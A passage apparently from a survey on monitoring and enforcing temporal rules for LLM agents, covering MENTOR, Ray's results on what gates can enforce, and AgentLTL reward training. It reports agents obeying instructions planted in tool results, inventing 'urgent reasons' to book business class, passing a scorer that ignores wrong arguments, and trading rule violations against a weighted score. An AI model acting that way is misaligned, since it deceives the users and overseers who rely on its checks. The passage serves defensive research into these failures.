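The MENTOR paper calls the delay its method adds negligible, which holds for slower models. In one domain, Qwen3 took about 10 seconds per call with or without MENTOR. For Llama 3.1, the version of MENTOR that also changes the model's next-word probabilities raised the time from 0.6 to 2.3 seconds.

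Some benchmarks cannot measure compliance properly. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer for SOP-Bench, a different benchmark despite its name, ignores tool-call arguments. In 68% of the patient-intake runs that the scorer counted as successful, an unguarded Qwen3 agent registered a patient with details that did not match its own lookups.

### Why promises are harder to enforce than prohibitions

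The refund rule is a safety property, like the courier's ban on the wet corridor. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that must decide on each call before the call takes effect. The gate must be sound, so that no sequence of calls it lets through breaks the rule, and transparent, so that it never alters a sequence that obeys the rule. The paper shows that, if the propositions are always correct, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's automaton can recognise every sequence that has not yet broken it.

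Consider the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation":

1. The agent proposes a payment, which nobody can undo once the gate allows it.
2. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have sent the confirmation next, so it is not transparent.
3. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, so the gate is not sound.

The gate can enforce the refund rule by blocking only the refunds that the agent proposes without verification. A more powerful monitor could enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation. This would not work if the confirmation had to include a reference number generated only once the payment is complete.

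Agent-C records an error if the session ends before the agent has taken a promised action. ContrAgent can require the agent to take the promised action next, and can then block any other action as a violation. If the rule requires the action only "eventually", ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not act.

MENTOR blocks *done*, the call that ends the task, while a duty is open. This replaces the promise with a safety rule, "never finish with an open duty", which an agent can obey by never finishing. On MANTRA, MENTOR therefore stops blocking *done* after 25 calls, and each run ends after at most 40 calls.

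Ray also considers whether software can check a set of rules before anyone uses it. If rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a rule set forbids anything. An algorithm can always determine this if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed limit, and the rules meet some further restrictions. Such rules can still require authentication before access, cap the total paid to each recipient, and forbid sending anything after the user revokes permission.

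### What the log does not reveal

The refund monitor can always compute its automaton's state, because the log contains every call and result. However, the τ-bench policy accepts an email address, or a name and postcode, as proof of identity, so the monitor cannot detect an impostor who knows these details.

Suppose that 2% of people asking for refunds are impostors, and that half of the impostors and all of the genuine customers know the details. About 1% of those who pass the check are then impostors. The agent satisfies its formula in every session, but the shop still pays some impostors. Similarly, the courier obeyed a rule about its beliefs and still drove into water.

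Some rules require a judgement about content. To check "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", the monitor can look up the recipient in a list, but it needs a classifier to decide whether the text contains personal data. Ray proves that, for any tolerated rate of missed violations, no classifier can reduce its rate of false alarms below a minimum set by the information available to it.

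Misses also add up over a session, as risks do under a shield that sets a threshold for each action. The simplest way for Ray to keep the risk below 5% over 20 steps is to keep the miss rate below 0.25% per step.

Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were harmful. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the calibration method set every judge to block everything, solely because the sample was too small. Each calibration used half of the 35 harmful instructions, and the method adds one miss as a precaution, so it could not certify a miss rate below about 1/19, or 5.3%, even for a perfect judge. With a permitted rate of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of harmful instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones.

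A gate can also change what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate, using tool results that contained planted instructions. In 34 tasks the agent carried out the planted instruction only without the gate, and in 5 only with it. Logs from an agent running without a gate are therefore not enough to fully predict how it will behave with one.

MENTOR uses a language model to turn requests and free-text results into labels, such as "distance of at least 500 km". The rest of the check is deterministic, but labelling errors carry through to its result, as with the reward machines that have unreliable detectors. In one MANTRA domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on 2% to 7% when open models without special training supplied them. In a retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference.

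The labels also determine whose reasons the system accepts. Unguarded agents often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. MENTOR accepts a reason only if it appears in the user's request, so the agent can't justify the booking with a reason it made up, though a user still can.

### Training with the same rules

The results so far come from checking finished models, whose weights stay the same. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of temporal rules both to check calls and to train a model. They give each rule a weight and score a run by

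C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Used as a check, the rules blocked a violating call and returned a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This raised the average scores of five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.60 to 0.87, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four models, because they could no longer recover. Rules containing "eventually" affected only the final score.

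Elkoussy and Perez trained a model with 4 billion parameters, using C as half of the reward. The other half combined the correctness of the answer with the similarity of the calls to a reference solution. On two procedures that the model had not seen in training, its average score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers from 8% to 46%. It also improved on familiar procedures with unfamiliar tool names. Because C was only half of the reward, the temporal rules may not account for all of the gain.

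This is evidence that a temporal reward can teach a general habit of following procedures, but it comes from one small model and artificial arithmetic tools. The reward also allows trade-offs that the formulas forbid. With ten equally weighted rules, an agent that skips only the identity check still scores 0.9. The model broke some rules even after training, so a shop that requires an identity check before every refund would still have to block refund calls made without one.
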